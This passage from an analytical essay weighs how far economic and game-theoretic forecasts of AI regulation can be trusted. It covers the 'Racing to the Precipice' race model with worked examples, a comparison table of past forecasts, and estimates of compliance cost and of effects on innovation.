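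Researchers can still test some parts of GATE by comparing the computing power of AI systems with the share of work that companies have handed over to them. They can also compare simulated AI investment with actual investment, which is far lower than in the model's standard run. Either real investors are too cautious or the model leaves out something that holds them back.

### Models of an AI race

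In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford published *Racing to the Precipice*, which models the race to build powerful AI as a game between teams. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how hostile the teams are.

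Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects s × (1 − e). It will therefore stay behind only if

s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility (e = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

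If a law requires a safety level of at least 0.5 and binds both teams, the rival cannot go below that level, so the leader can raise its own to about 0.8 without losing. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 20%. If the law binds only the leader, the rival wins by choosing just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80%. The same game therefore supports both the campaign for an international agreement and the argument that national rules would help a less careful competitor. Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which would count against some disclosure rules.

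Nobody can observe s, e or the probability of disaster, so no one can fit the game to data. It also leaves out customers, courts and investors, any of whom might punish a careless company. But it does predict that companies will shorten their safety testing when a rival's model is close behind, and records of testing periods that showed no such pattern would be evidence against it.

### Four features of forecasts that can be trusted

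Comparing these forecasts with the ones that evaluators have scored suggests asking whether the rule sets a price or a quantity, whether anyone has measured how people respond to similar changes, whether the outcome can be counted, and whether there is an earlier similar case.

| Forecast | Price or quantity | Response measured before | Countable outcome | Earlier case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
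| Traffic after a city toll | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since London | Ratios of about 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Orders and tips under the courier pay floor | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, for drivers | Orders close, tips far too high |
| Carriers' bids in the incentive auction | Yes | Poorly | Yes | Yes | 3.7 times too high |
| Price rises after consumer goods mergers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually too high, but useful for ranking |
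| Compliance cost of AI rules, per company | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not yet known |
| Effect of AI rules on innovation | No | Hardly | Partly | Partly | Not yet known |
| Effect of AI rules on catastrophic risk | No | No | No | No | Probably never known |

A forecast's accuracy seems to depend most on whether the model uses measurements of how people and firms respond. Forecasts of the incentive auction misjudged what carriers would pay, despite a fixed quantity, a countable outcome and dozens of earlier sales. The NAFTA models failed for a similar reason. Merger simulations rank mergers fairly well, although the rule sets no price, because shop data record how customers switch between products. This pattern comes from a handful of cases sorted after the results were known, so it is a reasonable but untested guide.

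Among forecasts for AI rules, those of compliance cost per company deserve the most weight. Companies' timesheets and invoices will show the true cost, the GDPR and medical device rules offer partial precedents, and the estimates rely on relatively few assumptions about behaviour. The assumed wage is a weak point. Experts at a workshop for the CEPS study thought €32 an hour was too low, and at the Californian wage the same 343 hours would cost about €26,600 instead of €10,977. A reader might therefore treat the cost per company as correct to within a factor of two or three, provided it describes the right kind of company. Forecasts of total cost deserve less trust because they also depend on how many systems or businesses the rule covers. For US environmental rules, too, agencies forecast the cost per unit better than the total.

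Forecasts about innovation deserve much less weight. The Commission gave no figure, saying that the result would depend on whether higher costs discouraged AI projects more than greater trust increased demand. Mueller's forecast of a 20% fall in investment assumes a particular response to higher costs and no gain from trust. The effect may still be large. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store and estimated in 2022 that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Few people may miss some of those apps, but the study shows that researchers can measure such effects afterwards, and that a forecast of zero would also be a guess.

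Numerical estimates from models of catastrophic risk deserve the least weight. The 70% in the race example comes entirely from the chosen values of Δ and e. The game can still help identify which facts an argument depends on, such as whether a rule would bind every competitor.

### The alternative is often a guess

If officials ignored every weak model, they would probably rely on intuition, lobbying or a comparison with the most recent events, and these can be worse guides. Surveys of Stockholm's drivers, for instance, predicted the effect of the congestion charge much less accurately than the transport model did. Critics can also check a published model's assumptions, which they cannot do with an official's intuition. Genest and Williams could correct California's cybercrime forecast because the assessment set out its growth rates, reporting share and prevention rate.

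This argument is strongest when analysts publish their assumptions and correct the mistakes that others find, and weaker when people trust a number simply because a model produced it. Ordinary judgment would have caught the error in the Californian forecast, which put losses in 2036, including unreported crime, at about $523 billion. Genest and Williams point out that this is roughly the current output of the state's whole business and professional services sector, and that companies facing such losses would protect themselves without waiting for a regulator.
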